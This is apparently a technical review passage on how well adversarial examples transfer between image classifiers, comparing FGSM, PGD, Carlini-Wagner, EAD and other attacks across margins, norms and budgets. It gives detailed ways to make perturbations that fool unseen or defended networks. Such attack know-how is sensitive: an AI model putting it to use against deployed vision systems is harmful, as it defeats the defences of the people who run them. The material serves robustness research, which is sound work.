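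Su and colleagues' other findings agree with the earlier sections. A larger budget improved transfer for both FGSM and I-FGSM. Using fewer iterations also improved transfer, but Su and colleagues set the step size to $\epsilon/T$, which makes the perturbation shrink as the number of steps grows.

Su and colleagues probably understated the benefit of a higher $\kappa$ because of how they counted successes. They divided by all the examples an attack produced, including those that failed on the source network, and the attack failed more often at high $\kappa$. If high-confidence examples transfer better but the attack finds fewer of them, the victim error rate will rise only slightly. With $\kappa = 40$ and a random target class, the attack almost never succeeded on one of the small MobileNets, although that network was among the easiest to fool with a small perturbation. Su and colleagues attribute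 this to differences in logit range between networks.

### What a margin of 30 costs

The most informative experiment is the one that reports perturbation sizes alongside transfer. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, trained ten copies of each of several networks from different random starting weights, attacked each copy, and tried the examples on the other nine. They used only images that both networks classified correctly, and they counted transfer among the examples that fooled the source. They trained some networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and others with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Carlini-Wagner ran for 100 iterations, and PGD ran for 40 with a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

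| Network and training | Transfer, $\kappa=0$ | Transfer, $\kappa=30$ | L2 norm, $\kappa=0$ | L2 norm, $\kappa=30$ | Transfer, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 3.9% | 82.9% | 0.18 | 0.99 | 89.9% |
| VGG11, SGD | 6.3% | 95.1% | 0.30 | 1.19 | 58.6% |
| VGG11-BN, SGD | 3.4% | 86.8% | 0.24 | 1.04 | 83.0% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 3.1% | 25.1% | 0.14 | 0.27 | 98.2% |
| VGG11, Adam | 1.9% | 5.9% | 0.23 | 0.37 | 51.8% |
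| VGG11-BN, Adam | 1.4% | 8.5% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 49.1% |

(VGG11-BN is VGG11 with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers.)

At $\kappa = 0$, very few Carlini-Wagner examples transfer, even between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. DeepFool, another minimum-norm attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary, does little better. Its transfer rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) were between 1.5% and 15.8%. Poor transfer therefore isn't specific to Carlini-Wagner and seems to come with stopping at the boundary. Ravikumar and colleagues attribute it to low confidence combined with perturbations "tailored for a specific network". The linear example shows that low confidence alone would be enough to cause poor transfer.

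Setting $\kappa$ to 30 made a large difference for the networks trained with SGD and a modest one for those trained with Adam. Perturbation size may explain this, since the higher margin made the perturbation 5.6 times as long on the SGD-trained ResNet-18 but only 1.9 times as long on the Adam-trained one.

If these networks were linear, the ratio of the two lengths would be $1 + 30/s$, which lets us estimate the clean lead $s$ as about 7 logits for the first ResNet-18 and 34 for the second. Across all the networks in the experiment, including those trained on CIFAR-100, the estimates are 5 to 11 logits with SGD and 19 to 51 with Adam. These estimates are rough because real networks are nonlinear and 100 iterations may not find the shortest perturbation, but the two ranges don't overlap. They suggest that a margin of 30 was much more demanding, relative to the clean lead, for the SGD-trained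 networks than for the Adam-trained ones.

Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, may explain the difference in logits. Ravikumar and colleagues mention it only for the networks trained with SGD. Without it, a network can keep increasing its logits to lower its training loss.

PGD's results on VGG11 also suggest large logits. PGD fooled the Adam-trained source model on only about 3,300 images, while Carlini-Wagner fooled it on about 8,300. Carlini and Wagner found a similar pattern in distilled networks, whose logits are so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. An attack that follows that gradient then fails, but one based on differences between logits still works.

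### Is the source or the victim responsible?

The low rates in the table come from using Adam-trained networks as sources, since transferred examples can easily fool these networks. Ravikumar and colleagues tested this by using source and target networks trained with different optimizers, again with $\kappa = 30$. Examples built on an SGD-trained ResNet-18 fooled Adam-trained ones 88.3% of the time, but only 14.9% transferred in the other direction. For VGG11, the two rates were 86.2% and 5.4%.

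Most of this asymmetry probably comes from giving two sources with different logit scales the same $\kappa$. With PGD, examples from the Adam-trained ResNet-18 transferred slightly better than those from the SGD-trained one, at 95.3% against 91.6%. The other two architectures favoured SGD-trained sources by only 12 or 13 points, compared with 50 and 81 for Carlini-Wagner. Ravikumar and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the networks themselves, and suggest mixing Adam-trained and SGD-trained networks in an ensemble to make it harder to fool, but the PGD results don't really support that reading.

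The simplest remedy would be to set $\kappa$ separately for each source model, for instance as a multiple of the model's average logit margin on clean images. The attacker has the source model, so they can easily measure this margin.

### Confidence or size?

The SGD-trained networks also suggest how much of $\kappa$'s benefit is due to size. Here are all six from both datasets at $\kappa = 30$, sorted by the length of the perturbation:

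| Network and dataset | L2 norm | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11-BN, CIFAR-100 | 0.82 | 46.9% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 65.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.96 | 82.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 82.9% |
| VGG11-BN, CIFAR-10 | 1.04 | 86.8% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 1.19 | 95.1% |

Every row has the same margin, and a larger perturbation always comes with a higher transfer rate. Six networks are too few to prove much, and they also differ in other ways.

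The Adam-trained networks show no such order. The two ResNet-18s had the smallest perturbations of the six and the highest transfer rates, 25.1% and 36.2%, while the VGG networks' rates were at most 15.2%. ResNet-18 also had the highest PGD transfer rates of the Adam-trained networks, so copies of it probably share more of their harmful directions, which is equivalent to having a larger $r$.

In a linear model, the effect of confidence can't be separated from the effect of perturbation size, because lowering the source model's score further means making the perturbation longer. In a real network, two perturbations of equal length can produce different margins on the source model. The one with the larger margin might transfer better, or it might just fit the source model more closely without transferring better. None of these experiments varies confidence while holding perturbation size fixed,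 so they don't show how much confidence contributes on its own.

### Why the results on digits and photographs differ

Large logits explain much of the difference between the SGD and Adam rows, but they can't be the only reason that raising $\kappa$ helped so much on MNIST and so little on ImageNet. The size of the perturbation before $\kappa$ is raised is probably just as important. If a high $\kappa$ made an untargeted ImageNet perturbation 5.6 times as long, as it did for the SGD-trained ResNet-18, its RMSE would grow from 0.16 to only about 0.9 grey levels. On MNIST, the RMSE was already 16 grey levels before $\kappa$ was raised.

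The victims also differ in how closely they resemble the source network. Carlini and Wagner's pair shared an architecture, as did the networks in the tables above, but most of Su and colleagues' pairs didn't. In Su and colleagues' study, I-FGSM examples transferred almost perfectly between networks of different depths within the DenseNet, ResNet and VGG families, but often much worse to networks outside the family. In the formula, $r$ is smaller for an unrelated victim, so the attack needs a larger $\kappa$. Ravikumar and colleagues also tried pairs of different architectures, and reported much lower transfer on ImageNet than on the CIFAR datasets, especially for Carlini-Wagner, even at $\kappa = 30$.

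A high $\kappa$ also produces larger changes to individual pixels. On the SGD-trained ResNet-18, it raised the largest change to any pixel value from about 5 grey levels to 22, nearly three times PGD's limit of 8. The perturbation's L2 norm was still smaller than PGD's, at 0.99 against 1.41, because Carlini-Wagner concentrates its changes on influential pixels. Whether the high-confidence perturbation is larger or smaller than PGD's therefore depends on the norm.

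### The Carlini-Wagner loss inside a fixed budget

Besides its distance term, the attack has an unusual loss, which could also be the reason for its poor transfer. One can check by keeping the loss and dropping everything else. Zhang and colleagues ran I-FGSM with a budget of 16/255 and 20 steps of 4/255 on ResNet-50, once with cross-entropy and once with the Carlini-Wagner loss. They tried the examples on five other ImageNet networks, and repeated the test with momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients added. These are the averages over the five victims:

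| Attack and loss | Victim error rate | Average rank of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, cross-entropy | 69.8% | 37 |
| I-FGSM, Carlini-Wagner loss | 69.2% | 17 |
| With the additions, cross-entropy | 95.5% | 194 |
| With the additions, Carlini-Wagner loss | 93.2% | 72 |

Under plain I-FGSM, the two losses fool the victim models about equally often, with the Carlini-Wagner loss slightly better on two of the five and slightly worse on three. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where Zhang and colleagues used momentum, each victim's error rate differed by at most 2.4 points between the losses. So the loss doesn't explain why Carlini-Wagner examples transfer so badly. The likely remaining causes are the distance term and the early stop at the boundary.

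These runs correspond to a very high $\kappa$. According to Zhang and colleagues' formula for the gradient, the loss never flattens, so the attack keeps changing the input for all 20 steps.

The losses do differ in how far the correct class falls in rank. To see why, take Zhang and colleagues' example of a classifier with three classes, A, B and C, whose logits are 1, 0.2 and −1.2. The correct class is A, and the probabilities are 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. Each loss pushes on the logits as follows:

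| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.36 | +0.29 | +0.07 |
| Carlini-Wagner | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A sign-based attack depends only on the relative weights that the loss gives to the classes. Cross-entropy raises every wrong class in proportion to its probability, while the Carlini-Wagner loss raises only the highest-scoring wrong class. Raising one class is an efficient way to cross the nearest decision boundary, which is enough to make the victim model wrong. But if the attack raises only one wrong class, the correct class may well remain near the top of the ranking.

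Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with a third loss that raises all the wrong classes equally. With plain I-FGSM, it pushed the correct class down to an average rank of 76 on the five victims, but raised their average error rate only to 71.3%. They also showed that dividing the logits by a very small number before computing cross-entropy turns it into the Carlini-Wagner loss, while dividing by a very large number turns it into their own loss. The scale of the source's logits therefore matters here too, because huge logits make cross-entropy behave much like the Carlini-Wagner loss.

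A larger margin on the source model appears to help targeted attacks within a fixed budget. *Logit Margin Matters* compared three losses on targeted examples built on ResNet-50 and tested on VGG-16. With cross-entropy, the target class's lead over the other classes rose quickly in the first few iterations and then stalled. With the logit loss, the lead kept growing, and the examples transferred much better. Both losses had the same budget, so the budget can't explain the difference. But the losses also push the image in different directions, and an attack that keeps changing the image may use more of its budget, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

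## Which attack transfers best at equal distortion?

Su and colleagues ranked I-FGSM above Carlini-Wagner after comparing perturbations of very different sizes. A fairer test gives every attack the same distortion, but the experimenter still has to choose a norm to measure it in, and that choice can determine which attack transfers best.

The linear example shows how. The source has weights (2, 1, −1) and the victim has (1, 2, 1). FGSM moves the input against the signs of the source's weights, while Carlini-Wagner moves it against the weights themselves. Each direction lowers the victim's score by the following amount per unit of size:

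| Direction | Per unit of L-infinity norm | Per unit of L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, (1, 1, −1) | 2.00 | 1.15 |
| Carlini-Wagner, (2, 1, −1) | 1.50 | 1.22 |

FGSM transfers better at equal L-infinity distortion, and Carlini-Wagner transfers better at equal L2 distortion. Each attack perturbs the input in the direction that works best against the source model under its own norm, and here that advantage carries over to the victim model.

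### Three attacks clipped to the same range

*Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) compared FGSM, I-FGSM and Carlini-Wagner directly. The experiments used 497 photographs from five randomly chosen classes. Five networks, two VGG and three Inception, had all classified these photographs correctly and confidently. Averaging the predictions within each family added two ensembles, making seven classifiers to use as sources and victims.

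They first ran each attack at a strength that fooled nearly every image on the source, without worrying about how the result looked. FGSM took one step of 100 grey levels, I-FGSM took 100 steps of one level, and Carlini-Wagner ran for 100 iterations with $\kappa = 50$. They then clipped the finished perturbations so that no pixel value differed from the original by more than a set limit, and repeated this for limits from 0 to 150. These are the average error rates over all the classifiers, using a strong source for each attack:

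| Clip, in grey levels | FGSM, from the VGG ensemble | I-FGSM, from VGG19 | Carlini-Wagner, from VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| 20 | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| 30 | 71% | 81% | 71% |
| 40 | 77% | 86% | 77% |
| 70 | 90% | 89% | 88% |

I-FGSM leads by 7 to 10 points at clips of 20 to 40, and the three attacks are about level at 10 and at 70. Petrov and Hospedales give no error bars. With 497 images, the standard error of a single classifier's error rate is about two points, so the gaps at 10 and 70 are too small to be meaningful, but I-FGSM's lead at 20 to 40 is probably real. But five classes are a narrow sample, and the lead appears at clips larger than the 16 grey levels that most researchers now allow.

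The tie at 10 may also understate I-FGSM. At small perturbations it transferred best from the VGG ensemble, but its column uses VGG19 throughout.

A bigger problem is that the averages include the source model and classifiers that overlap with it, which inflates FGSM's average most. FGSM's source was an ensemble of VGG16 and VGG19, so its average includes three such classifiers out of seven, the ensemble and its two members. The other two attacks used VGG19 as the source, so their averages include only two, VGG19 and the ensemble.

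At a clip of 40, FGSM's average error rate of 77% means that its rates on the seven classifiers add up to 539. The three classifiers it had seen can contribute at most 300, so the other four must average at least 60%. The same calculation gives at least 80% for I-FGSM and 68% for Carlini-Wagner over their five unseen classifiers. FGSM's true figure will be higher if it didn't fool the VGG networks on every image. Still, I-FGSM's lead on unseen models was probably larger than the table suggests, and Carlini-Wagner may have transferred slightly better than FGSM.

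Using different source models for different attacks also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Someone comparing how well attacks transfer should use the same source model for every attack, or average each attack's results over the same set of source models.

### What clipping does to each attack

Clipping a finished perturbation to a smaller budget can give a different result from running the attack with that budget, and the effect differs across the three attacks. FGSM is unaffected, because a step of 100 clipped to 20 gives the same image as a step of 20.

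Most of I-FGSM's gradients come from images already outside the final limit, so they may not suit the clipped image. But running 100 steps also helps I-FGSM. In the earlier toy model, where a pixel follows its preferred direction in 66% of the steps, 100 steps of one grey level move a typical pixel by about 32. Clipping at 10 or 20 leaves most pixels at the limit, so I-FGSM no longer has the small perturbation that puts it at a disadvantage in ten-step tests. Clipping at 70 changes almost nothing, so I-FGSM's RMSE stays at about 33 while FGSM's approaches 70.

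This would explain why I-FGSM gains only three points between clips of 40 and 70 while FGSM gains 13. Petrov and Hospedales noticed something similar when I-FGSM attacked the VGG ensemble. The attack converged so quickly that it didn't change the images enough to fool the Inception networks at the larger clips. If the toy model is roughly right, I-FGSM led by nine points at a clip of 40 with a smaller perturbation than FGSM's (an RMSE of about 32 against 40), so its direction must have been better.

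Petrov and Hospedales set Carlini-Wagner's learning rate to 7, which may have made the attack behave much like FGSM. Otherwise, clipping ought to hurt Carlini-Wagner most, because it normally makes its largest changes to the most influential pixels. The attack usually runs on the Adam optimiser, whose first step moves every variable by about the learning rate, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. In the hyperbolic tangent formula, a move of 7 makes almost any pixel nearly black or nearly white. Clipping the change to 20 then leaves most pixels changed by exactly 20, with signs taken from a single gradient, as in FGSM. Later iterations may undo some of this, so it's only a guess, but the Carlini-Wagner figures are within two points of FGSM's in every row.

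Petrov and Hospedales deliberately chose such strong settings to make the three attacks comparable. As a result, their Carlini-Wagner results are weak evidence of how the attack transfers in its usual form.

They also plotted the results against structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. They preferred SSIM because the L-infinity norm does not measure how many pixels change. The SSIM plots were consistent with the L-infinity plots but showed somewhat clearer differences between classifiers. They had also tried the Inception Score, which measures the quality of generated images, but it showed no pattern as the clip grew.

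### Three attacks at the same RMSE

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) matched the average RMSE instead. It used 100 ImageNet photographs that all five of its networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) classified correctly. It tested FGSM, the L2 version of FGSM (a single step along the raw gradient), and an attack that optimises the image with Adam for 100 iterations.

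The Adam attack is related to Carlini-Wagner but not identical to it. Liu and colleagues defined it with a distance term, but set the term's weight to zero after finding that Adam stays near the clean image anyway. They controlled perturbation size through the learning rate. In a preliminary test, they instead penalized perturbations smaller or larger than a set size, and the examples transferred about equally well.

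The first column below averages their results over every pair in which the source and victim models differ. For the other two columns, they attacked four networks together and tested the examples on the fifth.

| Attack | One source, RMSE about 23 | Four sources, RMSE about 17 | Four sources, targeted, RMSE about 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam optimisation | 80% | 97% | 32% |
| One step along the raw gradient | 82% | 79% | 1% |
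| FGSM | 74% | 78% | 1% |

(The first two columns give victim error rates. The third gives the share of images to which the victim assigned the chosen class.)

With one source, the two attacks that follow the size of the gradient beat FGSM, which uses only its sign. The linear example predicts this order when the L2 norm is equal. FGSM has the smallest L-infinity norm because it spreads its changes evenly, while the others must change some pixels by more than 23 to reach the same RMSE. A limit on the L-infinity norm would therefore force the other two attacks to make smaller changes and could reverse the result.

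The Adam attack averages two points below the raw-gradient step, but this is weak evidence about optimisation in general. Most of the gap comes from using GoogLeNet as a source. Without it, the two averages are within one point, and with only 100 images, even the original gap could be due to chance.

With four source models the order changes, and the Adam attack leads the single-step ones by about 18 points. Repeated steps evidently make much better use of several models than one step does. Liu and colleagues suggest that a single step does badly because the models' gradients are almost perpendicular, so the combined gradient is a poor direction for any one of them. An optimiser that has fooled one model can keep changing the input to fool the others. For targeted attacks, the single-step methods failed almost completely.

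A ranking at equal distortion can depend on how many source models the attacker has. With only one, FGSM might be a reasonable choice because its single step takes little compute, but an attacker with four should choose another attack.

### The same attack at two sizes

Liu and colleagues also ran the Adam attack with a learning rate of 0.125 instead of 4. The average RMSE fell from about 23 to 1.3. The attack still fooled its source model on every image, but the average error rate of the victim models fell from 80% to 8%.

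This is close to a direct test of why minimum-norm examples transfer badly. Both runs used the same loss, optimiser and images, and neither penalised distance from the original image. The longer steps may also have changed the perturbation's direction, so its size may not account for all of the 72 points. But the result shows that optimisation-based examples can transfer about as well as gradient-step ones when their perturbations are equally large.

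An RMSE of 23 is large enough to damage an image generally, so Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise of about the same size as a control, testing 100 random versions of each photograph. The five networks misclassified 22.5% of the noisy images on average, ranging from 14% for ResNet-101 to 33% for GoogLeNet. The attacks therefore caused far more errors than noise would, but generic damage could account for up to about a quarter of their successes. At an RMSE of 14, the noise caused errors on only about 9% of images, so generic damage should be less of a concern at budgets near 16, at least for networks of that period.

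The average cosine between two models' gradients was small, at 0.01 to 0.04, but still roughly four to fifteen times what chance would produce. For images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003.

### The smallest perturbation that transfers

Another way to compare attacks is by the smallest perturbation that still transfers. This minimum size varies from image to image, so matching attacks only on average size can mislead.

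Suppose one image needs an RMSE of 4 to fool the victim and another needs 12. An attack that uses 8 on every image fools the victim only on the first. An attack that uses 4 on the first and 12 on the second has the same average but fools the victim on both. Its advantage comes from how it divides the distortion between images, not from better perturbation directions.

*Towards Transferable Adversarial Perturbations with Minimum Norm* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) builds a method on this idea. The attacker divides his own models into training models, which supply the gradients, and validation models, which stand in for the unseen victim so that the attack never queries it. He attacks the training models with a budget of 4 grey levels, then 8, 12, 16 and 20, each time starting from the previous result. He stops when the validation models' probability for the correct class falls below a threshold.

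They applied the method to three existing attacks: DI-FGSM, a version that also smooths the gradient (DTI-FGSM), and one that adds momentum as well (DTMI-FGSM). They scored each successful example by one divided by its size, so smaller changes earned more. The inverse of the average score is an equivalent budget, which is easier to read:

| Base attack | Success, fixed budget | Success, chosen per image | Equivalent budget, fixed | Equivalent budget, per image |
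|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 61.1% | 69.4% | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| DTI-FGSM | 57.3% | 67.9% | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| DTMI-FGSM | 63.9% | 69.4% | 8.7 | 7.4 |

The victim was Inception-ResNet v2, and each row shows the settings that gave the best combined score. Choosing the budget per image raised success by 5 to 11 points and made the successful perturbations smaller. Liu, Zhang and Zhang gave the fixed-budget attacks extra iterations to keep the comparison fair, but they don't say whether those attacks could also use the three validation models. If not, part of the improvement may come from using six models instead of three.

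Their entry to a 2021 contest used the same method and won against 1,558 other teams. Human referees gave zero to any image whose meaning had changed and graded the rest from 1 to 5 for quality. The entry beat the runner-up by 4.6% on the final score and by 23.9% on image quality, so the smaller perturbations looked better to people.

*HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) also searches for the smallest budget, but tests each attempt on the victim. It runs a fixed-budget attack on the source and doubles the budget until the victim makes a mistake. A binary search then looks for a smaller budget that still works, with up to 20 queries to the victim. Wu and colleagues combined this search with 41 implementations of existing attacks and tested over 1,700 configurations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

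Against four defended CIFAR-10 models, HORNET with PGD succeeded on 93.5 to 100% of images, while Carlini-Wagner succeeded on 0 to 5.2%. However, the two attacks worked under different conditions. Carlini-Wagner stopped at the source model's decision boundary and never queried the victim model, whereas HORNET could raise its perturbation budget up to the full pixel range, which is enough to replace the image entirely. HORNET's high success rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the size of its perturbations.

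Those sizes are hard to trust. For one adversarially trained victim, the reported median L-infinity norm with HORNET and PGD is 0.005, about one grey level. A simpler search over the same attack, in steps of 0.02, gives 0.24. If a budget of 0.005 fooled this victim on half the images, the simpler search should have succeeded on most of them at its first step. HORNET's medians against the defended victims are also almost the same as those against the undefended source, which suggests a measurement or reporting error.

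Wu and colleagues' ranking of attacks inside HORNET is more useful here. For each attack, they plotted the victim's accuracy against perturbation size and compared the curve with the best result from any attack at each size. An iterative attack came closest to the best curve in about 87% of source–victim pairs under L-infinity limits, 97% under L2 and all of them under L1. Single-step attacks came closest in the remaining pairs. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, came closest most often under all three limits.

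These percentages are less reliable than they look because they depend on the same measured sizes. Some of the ImageNet results for APGD under L-infinity limits also repeat the L2 figures exactly, probably because of a copying mistake. The results favor iterative attacks overall, as do the middle rows of Petrov and Hospedales' table, but HORNET alone wouldn't establish this.

Binary search has a weakness too, because it assumes that an attack that works at one budget also works at larger ones. Liu and colleagues found an image for which this was false. As they moved it along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152 switched between right and wrong answers several times. They therefore increased the budget in small steps. A binary search could settle on a larger budget and miss a smaller one that also works.

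### Matching size in a new experiment

Settling the ranking would require two comparisons. The first would give every attack the same L-infinity limit, say 4, 8 and then 16 grey levels, and report the RMSE each attack reached, to show which method works best under a fixed limit. The second would match the RMSE image by image and report the largest pixel change, to show which method's perturbation direction transfers better.

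Carlini-Wagner examples should be matched for distortion during the attack. The experimenter can search for the $\kappa$ that brings each image to the required RMSE, or use Liu and colleagues' penalty on perturbations of the wrong size. Scaling up a finished perturbation would keep its direction but move the image to a point the optimiser never evaluated, and clipping would remove the most important changes. PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss should have its own label.

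The experimenter should also use the same source models for every attack and leave them out of the averages, along with any ensemble that contains them. Liu and colleagues' results show why the test is worth repeating with several sources at once.

### Tuning and the choice of opponents

Default settings can affect transfer more than the choice of algorithm. In the simpler search that Wu and colleagues ran for comparison, with budgets up to 0.3, PGD fooled the adversarially trained victim on 74.9% of images, FGSM on 70.8% and I-FGSM on only 50.9%. PGD and I-FGSM are almost identical apart from the random start, so much of the 24-point gap between them probably comes from the number and size of the steps.

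Each attack therefore needs tuning before the final test. For I-FGSM and PGD, the experimenter should vary the step size and keep adding steps until transfer stops improving. Momentum needs a suitable decay factor, and Carlini-Wagner needs a suitable learning rate and enough iterations to converge at the required distortion. Success on the source model is a poor guide to transfer. Liu, Zhang and Zhang's validation models are a better one, and the experimenter can tune on them with separate images and reserve the victim models for the final test.

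In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks on unseen models and found several recurring faults in their evaluation. Some papers compare a new attack with older ones that had less information, and the advantage can disappear once the older ones get the same access. HORNET's comparison with Carlini-Wagner has this problem, since only HORNET could query the victim. A fair comparison would allow both attacks to query it, or neither.

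Suya and colleagues also object to giving every transfer attack the same number of iterations. A real attacker cares how long the attack takes, and one method's iterations can take many times as long as another's. They recommend comparing attacks after equal running time, which would let methods with faster iterations take more steps. For the three attacks here, it makes sense to report results both at equal running time and after each attack has stopped improving.

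Their third complaint is that most tests are too easy. Researchers usually train the source and the victim on the same data, although an attacker seldom has the victim's training set. Removing the overlap can greatly reduce success. Researchers should therefore also check a ranking that holds between two ImageNet networks on a victim with different training data.

### What to count

The main result should be the victim error rate on images that every model classifies correctly when clean, the measure Dong and colleagues used. The experimenter should also report the top-5 error rate and, as Liu and colleagues did, the error rate under random noise of the same RMSE.

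A curve over several sizes is more informative than a single figure, since Petrov and Hospedales' three attacks tie at one clip and differ by ten points at another. The images should come from many classes and be numerous enough to distinguish a real lead from chance. Because every attack uses the same images, only those on which exactly one of two attacks succeeds affect the comparison between them. If, out of 1,000 images, I-FGSM alone succeeds on 60 and FGSM alone on 40, I-FGSM leads by 20 images, or two points. If the attacks were equally good, chance would typically produce a difference of $\sqrt{60 + 40} = 10$ images, so a lead of twice that would be just large enough to take seriously.

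## Does changing the norm, or dropping it, help?

A larger budget makes a perturbation longer, while a different norm can also change its direction. Take the linear source with weights (2, 1, −1) again. For each norm, the table gives the perturbation within a limit of $\epsilon$ that lowers the source's score most, and how far it lowers the scores of the source and the two earlier victims:

| Limit on | Best perturbation, in units of $\epsilon$ | Source (2, 1, −1) | Victim (1, 2, 1) | Victim (1, −1, 1) |
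|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−1, −1, 1) | 4$\epsilon$ | 2$\epsilon$ | −$\epsilon$ |
| L2 | (−0.82, −0.41, 0.41) | 2.45$\epsilon$ | 1.22$\epsilon$ | 0 |
| L1 | (−1, 0, 0) | 2$\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |

The L-infinity row is the earlier FGSM direction, which spreads the change evenly, and the L2 row is the earlier Carlini-Wagner direction, which spreads it in proportion to the weights. An L1 limit restricts only the total change, so the best attack puts all of it into the most influential value. In a real image, that pixel soon reaches black or white and the attack moves on to the next one, so the result is a few large changes.

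FGSM never fools the victim with weights (1, −1, 1), but the L1 attack does once $\epsilon$ passes 1, because both models happen to use the first value in the same way. If a victim ignored the first value and agreed with the source on the other two, FGSM would transfer and the L1 attack wouldn't.

The rows can't be ranked because the same number sets a different limit in each norm. On an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, an L-infinity limit of 0.3 allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 8.4 and an L1 norm of up to 235.

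### EAD: Carlini-Wagner with an L1 term

EAD, the Carlini-Wagner variant that Su and colleagues tested, is short for elastic-net attack to deep neural networks. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, wrote its objective as

$$\min_{x'} \ c\, f(x') + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_1 + \|x'-x\|_2^2, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^n$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. To see what the extra term does, suppose that $f$ is linear near the image and that $g_i$ is its slope for pixel $i$. The best change to that pixel then has the size

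$$|\delta_i| = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{c\,|g_i| - \beta}{2}\Big)$$

If $c|g_i|$ is 1, 0.3 and 0.1 for three pixels, Carlini-Wagner changes them by 0.5, 0.15 and 0.05, while EAD with $\beta = 0.2$ changes them by 0.4, 0.05 and 0. To fool the model as thoroughly as Carlini-Wagner does, EAD needs a larger $c$, which mostly increases the changes to the influential pixels. EAD therefore changes fewer pixels, but by larger amounts.

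EAD applies the L1 term as a separate operation after each gradient step. It resets any pixel value within $\beta$ of the original to the original, and moves every other value back towards the original by $\beta$. The standard form of this algorithm moves values back by $\beta$ times the step size. EAD's step size starts at 0.01 and shrinks, so its L1 penalty is in effect at least a hundred times as strong as in the formula. That probably explains why a $\beta$ as small as 0.01 matters in the experiments.

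### A digit classifier trained against PGD

Mądry and colleagues had trained an MNIST network against PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and their lab held a contest to break it with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the same network without keeping to that limit. They built examples on three undefended networks of the same architecture and tried them on the defended one, using 1,000 test digits. For PGD and I-FGSM they tried budgets from 0.1 to 1 and reported the smallest one that gave the highest success rate. The sizes below are averages over the successful untargeted examples:

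| Attack | Untargeted success | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 | 68.5% |
| I-FGSM | 99.8% | 199.4 | 10.7 | 0.90 | 75.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa=10$ | 4.9% | 23.2 | 1.7 | 0.42 | 1.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa=30$ | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.76 | 69.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa=50$ | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.6 | 0.94 | 92.9% |
| EAD, $\kappa=10$ | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 | 27.4% |
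| EAD, $\kappa=30$ | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 | 85.8% |
| EAD, $\kappa=50$ | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 | 98.5% |

At $\kappa = 50$, EAD matches PGD's untargeted success with less than half the L2 norm and about a fifth of the L1 norm, and it beats PGD by 30 points on targeted attacks. Carlini-Wagner does nearly as well as EAD at the same $\kappa$, so the usual ranking of PGD above Carlini-Wagner does not hold here.

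However, PGD's sizes come from the budget at which its success peaked, and it might have fooled the network almost as often with a smaller budget. A budget of 0.8 is also large enough to produce the uniform grey square mentioned earlier, so success at that size means little.

EAD has a higher success rate than Carlini-Wagner at every $\kappa$ in the table, but which attack does better at equal distortion depends on the norm. At $\kappa = 30$, EAD succeeds 94.5% of the time with an L2 norm of 4.2 and an L1 norm of 34.3. Interpolating between the Carlini-Wagner rows suggests that Carlini-Wagner would succeed about 79% of the time at the same L2 norm and only about 31% at the same L1 norm. Carlini-Wagner does better under the L-infinity norm, reaching 99.1% with a largest change of 0.94, while EAD reaches 94.5% with 0.97. At $\kappa = 10$, the two attacks have about the same success rate at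 equal L2 norm, so most of EAD's lead in that row comes from its larger L2 norm.

With one source network instead of three, PGD still succeeded on 99.7% of untargeted examples. EAD with $\kappa = 50$ fell to 81.0% and Carlini-Wagner to 46.9%, and both needed $\kappa = 70$ to reach about 90% or more.

### A looser limit or a different one?

Sharma and Chen describe their attack, EAD, as relaxing the L-infinity constraint. In that norm it does, since the average largest change at $\kappa = 30$ is more than three times the contest's limit. But the contest also allowed perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 8.4 and an L1 norm of up to 235, and EAD's had half that L2 norm and about a seventh of that L1 norm. EAD made a few large changes instead of many small ones, so it exceeded what the contest allowed in the L-infinity norm but not in the other two. Replacing the contest's rule with an L2 limit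 of 8.4 would relax it, because the new limit would admit every perturbation the contest allowed as well as EAD's typical examples.

Changing the norm probably helped so much because of how this victim model was trained. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a network could resist changes of up to 0.3 by treating dark grey as black. That would stop FGSM and PGD at 0.3, but not an attack that turns a few black pixels white.

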